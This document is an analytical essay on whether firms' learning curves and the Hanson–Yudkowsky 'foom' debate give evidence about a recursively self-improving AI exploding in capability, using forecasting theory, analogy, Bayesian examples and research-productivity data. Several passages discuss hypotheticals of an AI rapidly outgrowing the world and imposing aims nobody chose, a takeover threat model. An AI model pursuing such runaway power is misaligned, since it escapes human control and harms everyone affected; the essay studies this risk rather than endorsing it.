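# Whether firm learning curves are a valid reference class for recursive AI self-improvement

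## Learning curves, intelligence explosions and the argument that links them

Firms tend to get better at making a thing the more of it they make. Engineers and economists have measured this since the 1930s, usually by plotting the cost of each unit against the number of units made so far, and they call the plot a learning curve. This record of steady improvement is now cited in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers expect that an AI system able to design better AI systems would start an accelerating process that would leave human ability far behind. Sceptics reply that firms have been improving themselves for centuries, that a large firm can already do far more than any one person, and that no firm has ever started such a process.

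The reply links factory learning, which is mostly a fall in cost, to an intelligence explosion, which would be an acceleration in AI capability. Because these are different quantities, inferring one from the other requires some care.

### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build. The labour cost of an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled, whether the total was going from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. Workers became more practised, and a longer production run also justified better tooling. Later researchers found the same pattern in ships, computer chips, solar panels and many other products. The usual formula is

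C(n) = C1 × n^(−b)

where n is cumulative output (everything the producer has made so far, including the current unit), C(n) is the cost of the n-th unit, C1 is the cost of the first, and b is a positive number that sets how fast costs fall. Some studies put defects per unit in place of cost.

Dividing C(2n) by C(n) gives 2^(−b), which does not depend on n, so, as Wright found, every doubling of cumulative output reduces cost to the same fraction of its previous level. Economists call this fraction the progress ratio. The name is a little misleading because a lower ratio means faster learning. A curve with a ratio of 80%, called an "80% curve", has a b of about 0.32.

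The middle column below shows the costs on an 80% curve when the first unit costs 100. The right-hand column adds a part of the cost, set here at 20, that practice cannot remove.

| Unit | Cost on an 80% curve | Cost if 20 of the first 100 can never fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 84 |
| 4 | 64 | 71 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 29 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.2 | 21 |

Comparisons between studies can be confusing because Wright plotted the average cost of all the aeroplanes built so far, whereas many later authors plot the cost of the latest unit. Over a long run, the latest unit's cost is 1 − b times the average to date, or about 68% of it on an 80% curve, but the slope is the same for both measures.

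### Three senses of "bounded"

The claim that firms learn only within limits can mean three things, and the differences matter a good deal for what follows.

They may mean that cost reaches a floor. The plain formula has no floor, so cost approaches zero as cumulative production keeps doubling. Making a real product still requires buying metal and waiting for paint to dry, so analysts often add a constant for the cost that learning can't remove, as in the right-hand column of the table. With that constant, progress effectively stops once the reducible part of the cost is gone.

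They may mean that each further unit of experience yields less. This is true of every learning curve, with or without a floor. On the 80% curve, the unit cost falls by 20 between the first unit and the second. It falls by only 2.7 between unit 512 and unit 1,024, or about 0.005 for each of the 512 additional units. Measured per doubling, though, the returns do not diminish, because every doubling cuts the unit cost by the same 20%.

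Or they may mean that progress does not accelerate in calendar time. The learning curve alone cannot settle this, because its formula does not include time. How fast costs fall each year depends on how fast cumulative output grows, so the same curve with the same exponent can give slowing, steady or accelerating progress. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 20%. If a factory builds 1,000 aeroplanes every year, then after its first year the next 20% cut takes one year, the one after that takes two, and the next takes four. If cumulative output doubles every year instead, costs fall exponentially, by 20% a year, for as long as the doubling lasts. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, any number of doublings fits inside two years.

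No factory could keep up the third schedule, because it would run out of customers, metal and floor space. But those limits come from the factory's surroundings. A firm whose costs fall can cut its prices, sell more and so gain experience sooner. This is a kind of feedback loop, and whether such a loop accelerates depends on how strong it is.

The sceptic's argument about AI needs this last sense, the one about calendar time, because an explosion is a claim about speed. A record of self-improving things whose progress per year does not keep speeding up would count against an explosion. A ceiling on intelligence would rule one out only if it lay close to the human level, and we can't infer where that ceiling might lie from the irreducible cost of an aeroplane. Diminishing returns per unit of effort would not rule one out either, because in recursive improvement better systems supply more and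 better effort.

### What an intelligence explosion is

The classic statement of the intelligence explosion argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make, because ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones. Good declined to guess what design principles they would use.

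An earlier version, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), set a lower threshold and required only a machine "good enough" to work on the design of a better one. Good wrote that people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

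*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, written in 2014 as notes for an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from an intelligence explosion. It defines recursive self-improvement as the process of an AI iteratively improving itself, and an intelligence explosion as a hypothetical event in which an AI goes rapidly from relatively modest ability to a superhuman level. The process doesn't require a single program to edit its own code, since an AI system can instead help produce a better AI system, which then helps produce the next. Recursive self-improvement also need not lead to an explosion, in which capability grows faster and faster until it far exceeds the human level. It might instead continue slowly or stop.

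Whether an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as Good claimed, depends on how large the improvements are and how quickly they come, and his definition specifies neither. If the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before, then every machine designs a better machine, as Good required, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Each generation might also take longer to arrive than the last.

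Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to settle the question from theory. Benthall treats prediction as a necessary part of intelligence and lists four ways a system could improve at it: computing more accurately, computing faster, starting from better prior assumptions, and having better data. Accuracy cannot go beyond perfect, hardware limits speed, a system has no intelligent way to revise assumptions that it holds independently of all data, and data has to come from outside. On this argument, a system that only rewrites itself cannot get far in prediction. But the limits on accuracy and speed are only upper bounds, and Benthall does not show that any actual system is near them. A system may also be able to buy hardware and gather data, as Benthall allows, and then the outcome depends on how hard those are to get. The argument from firms relies on examples of things that already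 improve themselves rather than on a theory of intelligence.

### The argument from firms

Good's reasoning isn't specific to machines, and it reads almost as well with "company" in place of "machine". People design companies, and a company can do many things that no individual can. Designing companies is intellectual work, so a sufficiently capable company should be able to design a better company, which should be able to design a better one still. Nothing like this has happened, so anyone who finds Good persuasive about machines needs to explain why the same reasoning fails for companies.

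In numbered steps, the firm argument runs:

1. Firms improve themselves, and what they improve includes their own means of improving.
2. No firm has ever done this explosively.
3. A self-improving AI system is like a firm in the respects that decide whether self-improvement explodes.
4. So self-improving AI is unlikely to explode.

The first two steps are a claim about history, which we can call the firm record. Few people would dispute the second step. The first is less secure than it looks, because a firm can cut its costs through repetition alone without getting better at improving, and a learning curve does not show whether it has done both. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which makes firms a reference class for AI, meaning a set of past cases used to estimate the outcome of a new one. The conclusion is probabilistic, and it can be no stronger than the similarity between firms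 and AI in step 3.

Consulting firms are an especially puzzling case. They study business methods for a living and have every reason to apply what they learn to themselves, yet none has set off a cascade in which each improvement made the next one come faster. There are at least four possible explanations, and not all of them support the sceptic. First, firms may run out of money, equipment and time before they run out of insight, and an AI system might well face the same shortages. Second, intelligence may not be general enough for skill at one task to turn into skill at redesigning whole organisations, which would also apply to machines. Third, markets and the surrounding culture may do most of the designing of firms, so that a single firm was never a closed loop. Fourth, firms may have no more general intelligence than the people in them, only more workers and working hours. In that case,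 no firm has ever met Good's starting condition, and the absence of a corporate explosion would be very weak evidence about a machine that did meet it.

### Hanson's version

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known person to argue explicitly from firms to the improbability of an intelligence explosion. He wrote about firms in this connection as early as 2008, in posts on an imaginary company called UberTool and on the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Those posts open the volume that collects his long dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI could improve itself very suddenly. The plainest statement of Hanson's argument came in March 2023, in the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023). According to the episode's description, we already have "superintelligences" in the form of firms, and they improve only slowly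 and incrementally.

Hanson was a little more guarded when speaking. In the transcript that Hanania published as *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he calls any ordinary corporation "a superintelligence of sorts" because it is much more capable than any individual human. He says corporations "do improve themselves" but "don't do it very fast." Some firms grow faster than others, as some cities do, and none of them takes over the world. Anyone who predicts that one AI system will improve at a wildly different rate has to explain why.

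Hanson's argument relies more on an economic claim than on this comparison. He argues that people already use everything they have to improve everything else, including code to improve code where they can, people to improve code, and code to improve warehouses. Investors move money to wherever improvement is cheapest, until a further dollar earns about the same risk-adjusted return everywhere. The growth we observe therefore already reflects people trying hard to improve things. If intelligence were underused, a fund that picked the companies with the smartest people should beat other funds, and Hanson expects that it would not. On his account, an explosion would require somebody to stumble on a much easier way of doing something very important.

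The fund test is weaker than the rest. Share prices already reflect what investors know about a company's talent, so the fund would fail to beat the market even if smart companies did improve much faster than others. Differences in intelligence between companies are also small compared with the difference Good had in mind. Hanania made a similar point in the conversation, arguing that human societies improve enormously faster than chimpanzee societies, so a being well above us in intelligence might improve faster than we do by a similar margin. Hanson answered by pointing to today's variation between rich and poor countries and between industries with more and less educated workers, and to the way investment evens out the returns. That is a good answer about differences within the human range, but it doesn't address the comparison with chimpanzees.

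Hanson was also arguing against something more specific than an intelligence explosion. He gave less than a 1% chance to a scenario in which one obscure venture outgrows the entire world before anyone can react, while its priorities change radically, so that it ends up imposing aims nobody chose. That figure covers the whole chain of events, so it is not his probability that self-improving AI accelerates. The historical evidence likewise includes two separate facts, that no firm has outgrown all the others and that no firm's own abilities have grown at an ever-increasing rate. The distinction matters because there could be an intelligence explosion in which many AI developers sped up together and none outgrew the rest.

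Others have compared AI to corporations without drawing Hanson's conclusion. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, includes a related counterargument. If highly competent agents with their own goals will come to control the future, the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so somebody needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. This counterargument is about danger in general and does not address the speed of improvement. *Superintelligence 5*, a later instalment of the reading-group notes, describes a "collective superintelligence", a system built from smaller intellects that people can improve by adding members or organising them better. It notes that the obvious examples, such as companies, governments and academic fields, move slowly compared with their own members. When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop of the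 American retail chain Target, an employee can react within seconds, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures that put the employee there. A firm can thus be far more capable than a person and still be slow to rethink anything. This would explain some of the slowness Hanson observed, and it is far from clear that an AI system would have the same limitation.

### From firms in general to learning curves

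Nearly everyone who compares self-improving AI to firms discusses firms in general terms. Hanson mentions that firms grow and improve, and Hanania offers the retailer Walmart as an example of a superintelligence that improves bit by bit against competition, but neither gives a rate of improvement. Learning curves are the best-measured part of the record on firms. They track named products over known quantities of output, sometimes for decades, and yield an exponent that researchers can compare between industries.

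The measurement also exposes the argument to two objections. One is that a learning curve holds the product and the task fixed. Wright's aeroplane gets cheaper, but the thousandth is the same design as the first. A falling cost can be restated as rising productivity, since a factory whose unit cost drops to a tenth makes ten times as much for the same money. But an intelligence explosion would consist of becoming able to do new things, which is different from making more of one thing.

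The other objection is that a firm can change its tools, layout or management, but it does not redesign its workers' brains, where the learning happens. Those brains are the firm's base learner, meaning the part of a system that does the learning. In an AI system, the base learner is the model, including its architecture and training procedure, all of which can be revised. *Superintelligence 5* lists two related advantages of digital minds: engineers could edit them easily without destroying the original, and could copy them at will. Hanania hinted at the same point when he asked Hanson whether it matters that an AI is "just code", and so perhaps easier to improve than anything Walmart has to move around in the physical world.

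## What makes one kind of case evidence about another

The firm argument uses firms as a reference class for self-improving AI. An AI system differs from a firm in dozens of ways, but that alone doesn't invalidate the argument. Insurers estimate a new driver's chance of crashing from the crashes of other drivers, no two of whom are alike, and the estimates are good enough to run a business on. So only some differences matter, and the dispute over firms and AI is largely about which ones.

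### One case, many classes

Suppose the new driver is 22, works as a nurse and lives in a village. Young drivers, nurses and villagers crash at different rates, and we can't tell from the rates alone which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises because one event belongs to many classes, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His advice is sensible for drivers, but for the first AI system able to redesign itself, the narrowest class is empty. Anyone who widens it until it has members must decide which differences to ignore.

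Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem arise for the rivals of the theory that probabilities are frequencies, though some philosophers regard it as a fault in that theory alone. One of these rivals is subjectivism, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief. So a sceptic who gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance as a matter of personal judgement still has to decide what sort of thing a self-improving AI is.

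An insurer that chooses a bad reference class at least finds out from its claims. The first self-improving AI is an individual case, and according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical methods cannot solve the reference class problem for an individual case, though they can keep it small for someone who makes many predictions at once.

There are at least four classes to put it in, and they disagree:

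| Class | What its members have done | What that suggests about self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Improved, never explosively | No explosion |
| Research fields | Kept advancing, usually with more and more researchers | Progress that lasts as long as the effort keeps growing |
| Economies | Grown steadily for long periods, with rare jumps to a much faster rate | Possibly a large and sudden jump |
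| Species | Almost all changed slowly, while humans transformed the planet | An explosion is rare but possible |

The third row comes from Hanson, even though he argues from firms. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a passage in which he counts perhaps four occasions when a faster mode of growth appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Extrapolating from these, he expected another transition to be substantially overdue within a century and to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. The world economy now doubles roughly every 20 years, so this growth would be about 240 to 1,000 times as fast.

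Hanson can consistently hold both views because he doubts that a single project will outgrow everyone else, and the growth series describes the whole economy. But someone who only wants to know whether self-improvement will speed up gets nearly opposite answers from firms and from economies. Yudkowsky would choose neither, since he compared the start of recursive self-improvement only to the origin of life, and only to suggest how large the event would be.

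Choosing among these classes requires some prior idea of which similarities matter. The forecasting essay *Multitudinous outside views* concludes that if this choice is subjective, a forecast from a reference class starts to look like a forecast from the details of the case.

### When the record beats the details

Psychologists call a forecast from a reference class the "outside view" and a forecast from the details of the case the "inside view". In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates the difference with a story about a textbook he was writing with a team. The team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague named Seymour how other teams had done on similar projects. Seymour estimated that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own forecast. Nobody on the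 team could have listed the events that would delay them, since each was too improbable to plan for, but the other teams' record already included delays of that sort.

Reference class forecasting grew out of such cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, traces the technique to papers that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It also cites the American Planning Association's advice to use it alongside traditional methods for non-routine projects. *The outside view*, a chapter of an online text on corporate decisions, describes the usual method, which is to start from the class's results and then adjust cautiously for whatever is unusual about the case. The chapter cites a 2012 study by Dan Lovallo and colleagues in which an outside view of private equity investments did better than the alternative.

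The outside view is more accurate in these cases partly because people making inside forecasts are optimistic about their own projects. Lovallo and Kahneman made that argument to executives in a 2003 article, *Delusions of Success*. Flyvbjerg (2003) replied that they had underrated a less innocent cause, the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. Both explanations attribute the error to the forecaster. They give us a reason to discount an AI company's predictions about its own products, particularly while it is raising money, but much less reason to think that a self-improving system would behave like a firm, because a forecaster's motives don't affect how fast the system improves.

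The method's good record also comes from a narrower practice than people often have in mind. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists many things that people discussing AI call the outside view, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and distrust of ideas that sound like science fiction. The original definition, which he quotes, was the statistics of a class "chosen to be similar in relevant respects" to the present case. The paper opens with someone's remark that we have to rely on outside-view considerations because nobody has ever seen AI take off. Kokotajlo answers that this is exactly backwards, because past take-offs are what would make an outside view effective.

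After a correction from Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on few cases and weaker similarities. The firm argument fits neither category well. It draws on millions of firms, but a self-improving AI differs from every one of them more than most of them differ from each other. Adding more firms would not fix this, just as a study of ten million nurses would give a very precise crash rate for nurses without showing whether that rate applies to a self-driving car.

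### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies to it

In his November 2008 post "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky tries to explain where the outside view stops working. He divides forecasting problems into three kinds. If we can predict each part of a system precisely, we can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before, as engineers did when they plotted the path of the first moon rocket before it flew. If a problem comes from "a barrel of causally similar problems" and people tend to be too optimistic about it, the results of past cases predict better than the details of the new one. If the underlying causes have changed, past results are unreliable too, and people end up arguing about which past cases count as similar. Yudkowsky thinks we can then only reason about the causes and draw loose, non-numerical conclusions where the considerations strongly favor one side, which he calls the weak inside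 view.

Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He would not have bet against someone who extended the trend from 2008 to 2015, when similar engineers would be doing similar work. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of superhuman AI. Human thought was a main cause of Moore's law, and every data point comes from a period when human neurons ran at the same speed. He argued that better-designed minds running a million times faster ought to speed up progress. He declined to say by how much, or even whether growth would remain exponential, since computing might quickly reach the limits of physics and then stop improving.

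A regularity depends on whatever produces it, so we shouldn't assume it will hold when those causes change. This seems right, and it seriously weakens any argument that cites the firm record without explaining it. But it doesn't yet show that firms are a bad guide to AI. Moore's law plainly depended on engineers' thinking, but it is far less clear what keeps firms from improving explosively. If the cause is that human brains stay the same, an AI that rewrites itself changes that cause. But such an AI may change very little if the cause is that experiments take months and factories take years.

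The weak inside view also lacks much of a track record. Yudkowsky looked for a historical case in which extrapolation and causal reasoning had disagreed about the effects of a change in underlying causes, and found it hard to think of one. His most dramatic example of a break with the past is the first molecule that copied itself, which no one would have predicted by extrapolating trends from the previous nine billion years. But he added that he might not have predicted what followed either, had he been watching at the time. The example therefore shows that extrapolation can fail, but not that causal reasoning would have done better.

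Hanson disputed the contrast between surface similarities and deep causes, arguing that whether a similarity is deep depends on the purpose. A hammer's texture and colour are irrelevant to the effort of carrying it, but they are what matters to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. He thought the growth of a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depends on its knowledge should be analysed with the concepts of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tested on other systems over decades. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), Hanson said he had tried to explain the pattern of past transitions by deeper causes, but Yudkowsky kept calling it surface similarity. When asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

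Another commenter on the same page raised a more practical worry. Anyone can dismiss an outside view as superficial and say that a detailed analysis would do better, but most such analyses do worse because they invite bias. Kahneman's textbook team could have called its book unprecedented, and any founder looking for investors can say the same about a startup. If calling a case new were enough to exempt it from the record of earlier cases, anyone could claim the exemption.

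Past cases can also be informative about a new technology when they involve the same difficulty. In another article from McKinsey Quarterly, Koller and Lovallo discuss the British company EMI, which developed the CT scanner, a machine that builds images of the inside of the body from X-rays. EMI relied on an inside view, tried to build everything in-house, and took about five years to release its first scanner. Competitors with similar X-ray technology and established sales networks overtook it, and EMI made losses and left the market. Although the scanner was new, the difficulty of selling medical equipment without experience was familiar, so a reference class built around that difficulty would have been informative.

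### The cause of the bound

Hanson defends his comparisons by saying that they capture causes, and Yudkowsky accepts the outside view where the causes are the same, so they agree on more than their exchange suggests. Philosophers who study arguments by analogy have reached a similar view, and have worked out in more detail what a shared cause must do for an analogy to hold.

A difference between two cases can strengthen an inference from one to the other, so counting similarities and differences, as textbooks often advise, fails. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives an example. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes are some evidence that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, while Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer. Because cold works against life, the microbes are better evidence for life on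 ancient Mars, even though today's Mars is more similar to Antarctica.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a good analogical argument in science should meet three conditions. The two cases must share observable properties, those properties must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer, and the second case must not lack anything essential to how the first one works. The last two conditions matter most here, and whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion we want to draw. For example, physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, and Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. Yet engineers still use the heat conduction equation that the analogy helped to produce, because it works wherever little heat turns into other forms of energy.

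Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogical arguments requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the similarities and the feature we want to infer. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. A difference between the cases counts against the argument only if it breaks that connection. Bartha (2020) grants the philosopher John Norton's point that analogical reasoning has no universal formal scheme, so we have to judge each argument by the facts about the two cases.

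In the firm argument, the feature we want to infer is a bound: self-improvement occurs but does not run away. Something holds firms to that bound. Bartha's conditions then give a usable test:

*A difference between firms and AI disqualifies firms as a reference class only if it removes or weakens the cause of the bound.*

The test rules out some objections. AI systems are software and firms are made up of people, but this difference is a reason to ignore firms only if the bound comes from something about people. Speed of thought matters if firms improve slowly because their staff think slowly, but it matters little if the staff spend most of their time waiting for test results. The difference that critics of the argument stress most, the ability to rewrite the base learner, has to pass the same test.

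A sceptic who says "no firm has ever done it" also needs to propose a cause, because without one we can't tell whether AI shares the bound. The record is still some evidence, since an unknown cause may well apply to AI too, but its strength depends on how many of the plausible causes would. A bound may also have several causes. If a shortage of equipment and the limits of human brains would each be enough to prevent an explosion, better brains alone would not produce one.

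Whether Douglas Engelbart's laboratory is good evidence about AI self-improvement depends on why its tools did not make it radically more productive. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team set out to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. It demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson regards this as the closest anyone has come to deliberately attempting rapid self-improvement through tools, but observes that the tools did not make the team radically productive even at improving tools. He argues that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky puts more weight on how quickly and directly a competitor's output feeds back into that competitor, and thinks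 this is why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

The same failed take-off therefore supports different forecasts. If Hanson's explanation is right, an AI project faces the bound too, unless many copies of the AI can replace the community, including the users. If Yudkowsky's is right, a system that improves whatever does the improving has escaped the bound. One laboratory's history isn't enough to show which explanation is right, particularly since the laboratory ran out of money.

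### What the firm record does to three hypotheses

A small calculation shows how much the firm record can move a forecast. Take three hypotheses:

- H1: anything that improves itself explodes.
- H2: an explosion occurs if, and only if, a system improves its base learner and the returns from doing so are high enough.
- H3: self-improvement never leads to an explosion.

H2 is close to what people who expect an intelligence explosion believe. Even Hanson, in a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes, describes them as expecting one soon after an AI system "can usefully modify its own mental architecture".

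Before looking at firms, suppose we give H1 a probability of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each. These are the priors. Next we need the likelihoods, meaning the probability of the firm record if each hypothesis were true. H1 predicts exploding firms, so the record would be very surprising, and we can give it a likelihood of 0.01 to allow for some unnoticed obstacle that stopped them all. H3 predicts the record with certainty. So does H2, if no firm has ever met its condition. Bayes' rule says to multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the sum of the products:

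0.2 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.802

H1 falls to 0.002/0.802, or about 0.2%, while H2 and H3 each rise to about 49.9%. The firm record therefore nearly rules out the idea that self-improvement is explosive in general, which matters because loose versions of Good's reasoning come close to that claim. But it doesn't help us choose between H2 and H3, the two hypotheses still in dispute, and adding more firms wouldn't help either, because the people in them would still have unaltered brains.

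Now suppose that firms partly met H2's condition, so that the likelihood of the record under H2 is 0.7. One way to read that number is as a 30% chance that at least one firm in history met the condition in full. H2 says such a firm would have exploded, and none did. The sum becomes 0.682, H2 falls to about 41% and H3 rises to about 59%. Larger chances have larger effects:

| Chance that some firm met H2's condition | H1 | H2 | H3 |
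|---|---|---|---|
| Before considering the firm record | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 0% | 0.2% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 41.1% | 58.7% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 28.5% | 71.2% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 90.5% |

The priors are invented, and other priors would change every figure in the last three columns. But whatever the priors, the firm record multiplies the odds of H2 over H3 by one minus the chance that some firm met H2's condition. If that chance is zero, the record doesn't change the odds, however long and well documented it is.

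H2's probability also differs from the probability that AI will explode, because a given AI system might fail H2's condition too. If H2 has a probability of 50% and we think there is an even chance that AI will ever meet its condition, H2 contributes only 25 percentage points to the forecast.

The phrase "high enough" in H2 lets its defenders say that the returns were too low whenever a firm improves how it learns and no explosion follows. This may be true, but if they can say it about every firm, no firm could count against H2, and they would have another way to declare each case new. To make H2 testable, they would have to say beforehand what counts as improving the base learner and how high the returns must be.

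## Do firms only refine a fixed product on a fixed task?

The factories in Wright's study built much the same aeroplane over and over. A critic of the argument from firms can object that this kind of improvement had to run out eventually, no matter who was learning.

The objection starts from the fact that any one design limits how far costs can fall. On the earlier 80% curve, where cost started at 100 and could never fall below 20, the factory has cut the cost by about 71 of a possible 80 by unit 1,024. What it learns from the next million units can lower the cost by at most about 9 more. The design sets this limit, so the curve would flatten however skilled the workforce was. Good's machine would design better machines, which is an open-ended task, and the critic sees no reason why it should run short of improvements in the same way.

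This disqualifies firms as a reference class only if firms fail to improve explosively because they run out of ways to improve a fixed design, and the AI's own task would not run out of improvements in the same way. The first condition is doubtful because firms change their products all the time.

### What happens when the product changes

In aircraft factories, design changes interrupt the learning curve. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, describes how changing a model partway through a contract makes the labour per aeroplane jump, then fall quickly back towards the old line. This bump was common enough to have its own name, a "scallop". When a factory starts a completely new model of a similar type, labour per aeroplane returns to its level for the first unit of the previous model, and the curve essentially starts again.

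The critic is right that much of what a factory learns is specific to one design. But aircraft makers routinely moved to new designs, each with new savings to find, and this did not lead to runaway improvement, so a lack of savings to find was not all that held them back. Labour hours also leave out the reason for changing the design. A new bomber may take as many hours to build as the first of the old model did but fly twice as far, and on the learning curve this looks like a setback.

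Hirschmann also studied oil refineries, where he found improvement both within a design and from one design to the next. His main example was the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Operators improved existing units by finding and removing bottlenecks. One unit had reached about 116% of its design capacity after a year and a half, and another about 125% after four years. Older units were improving more slowly because fewer bottlenecks remained to find. The critic would expect this if the stock of improvements to a given design is finite.

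The cost of building new units fell for a different reason. By 1955, matching the capacity of the original 1942 plant took a third of the steel and, after adjusting for inflation, a third of the money. Hirschmann credited most of this to better decisions about what to build, and much less to practice and better tools for building it. The fall in cost followed about an 80% curve, meaning that cost fell by about 20% each time total installed capacity doubled. He drew the curve through only two points, so it gives an average rate and can't show whether progress was slowing. For thermal cracking, an older process, the cost of capacity kept falling for 33 years.

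Whether a learning curve has a fixed product depends partly on what the analyst plots. A single plant runs out of bottlenecks to fix, while a succession of plants can keep improving for decades. But the task stayed the same throughout, since all these plants cracked oil.

Refining one product can make it harder for a firm to switch to another, as Ford's Model T shows. According to Commoncog's *Ford*, the car's average list price, in 1958 dollars, fell from $3,300 in 1909 to $950 by 1922, while yearly output rose from 18,000 to 1.3 million. William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne, who made the case famous in a 1974 Harvard Business Review article on the limits of the learning curve, fitted an 85% curve to the price. Price is only a loose guide to cost because Henry Ford believed in cutting the price first and finding the savings afterwards. But Abernathy and Wayne were more interested in the flexibility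 Ford gave up to get those savings. The company bought machinery that could make only this car, divided the work into narrow jobs, and began making its own parts and materials. When buyers in the 1920s began to want more comfortable closed cars, Ford could not easily follow. In 1927 it had to shut its plants for months to switch to the Model A, and it replaced or rebuilt tens of thousands of machine tools.

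The savings on the Model T would eventually have run out anyway, but the critic overlooks that achieving them made it more expensive to switch to the next design. Firms may therefore improve slowly partly because refinement and redesign interfere with each other. AI may not escape this problem. A program is cheap to replace, but a company that has spent billions on chips and data centres suited to one kind of model has a reason to keep making that kind.

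The Liberty ships come closer to pure repetition. American yards built more than 2,700 of these cargo ships to a standard design during the Second World War, and economists long treated the steep fall in labour hours per ship as a textbook case of learning by doing. In 2001 the economist Peter Thompson found in wartime records that the yards had kept adding equipment during the programme. Once he accounted for the new capital, the estimated learning effect shrank by about half. A smaller part of the measured gain reflected lower quality, since the hulls of hastily built ships were more likely to crack.

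Thompson's result weakens an argument on each side. If half of the improvement in a famous learning curve came from equipment that the government paid for, the sceptic can't treat the slope of a firm's curve as its rate of self-improvement. A curve also flattens when investment stops, so the critic can't assume that flattening means the design has no improvements left.

### From production to research

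The sceptic's best reply to the objection is that firms also do research, which has no fixed product. Researchers look for new discoveries rather than cheaper ways to repeat old ones. If open-ended work were enough to cause an explosion, research should already have caused one.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, provide the best-known measurements. They start from an identity:

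growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The growth rate is that of whatever the research aims to improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a maize field. The number of "effective" researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, so money spent on laboratory equipment counts as additional people. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers.

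Figures for a whole economy can mislead here, because researchers may spread out over more products as the economy grows. Research productivity could then appear to fall even if it stayed constant for each product. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examined individual products and firms. The clearest case is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so each contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

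They found declines nearly everywhere they looked:

| What they measured | Change in research productivity per year | Time for it to halve |
|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | −5% | 14 years |
| Chip density | −7% | 10 years |
| New drugs | −3.5% | 20 years |
| Sales of listed US firms | −11% | 6 years |
| US manufacturing firms | −8% | 9 years |

The results for firms are the most relevant to the firm argument but also the least secure, because Bloom and colleagues had to use growth in sales, market value or staff as a stand-in for new ideas. A firm's sales can rise because it bought a competitor, or fall because a new competitor entered the market. Research productivity rose in a minority of the American firms, but the general pattern was decline. A 2020 follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, cited by the blog Nintil, used the same method and also found declines among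 firms in China and Germany.

Whether ideas have become harder to find depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the paper, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies chip density by about three million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 was adding roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as a researcher in 1971. Percentages are a reasonable choice for economists, who want to explain steady percentage growth in incomes. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say which measure of chip progress is the better guide for AI.

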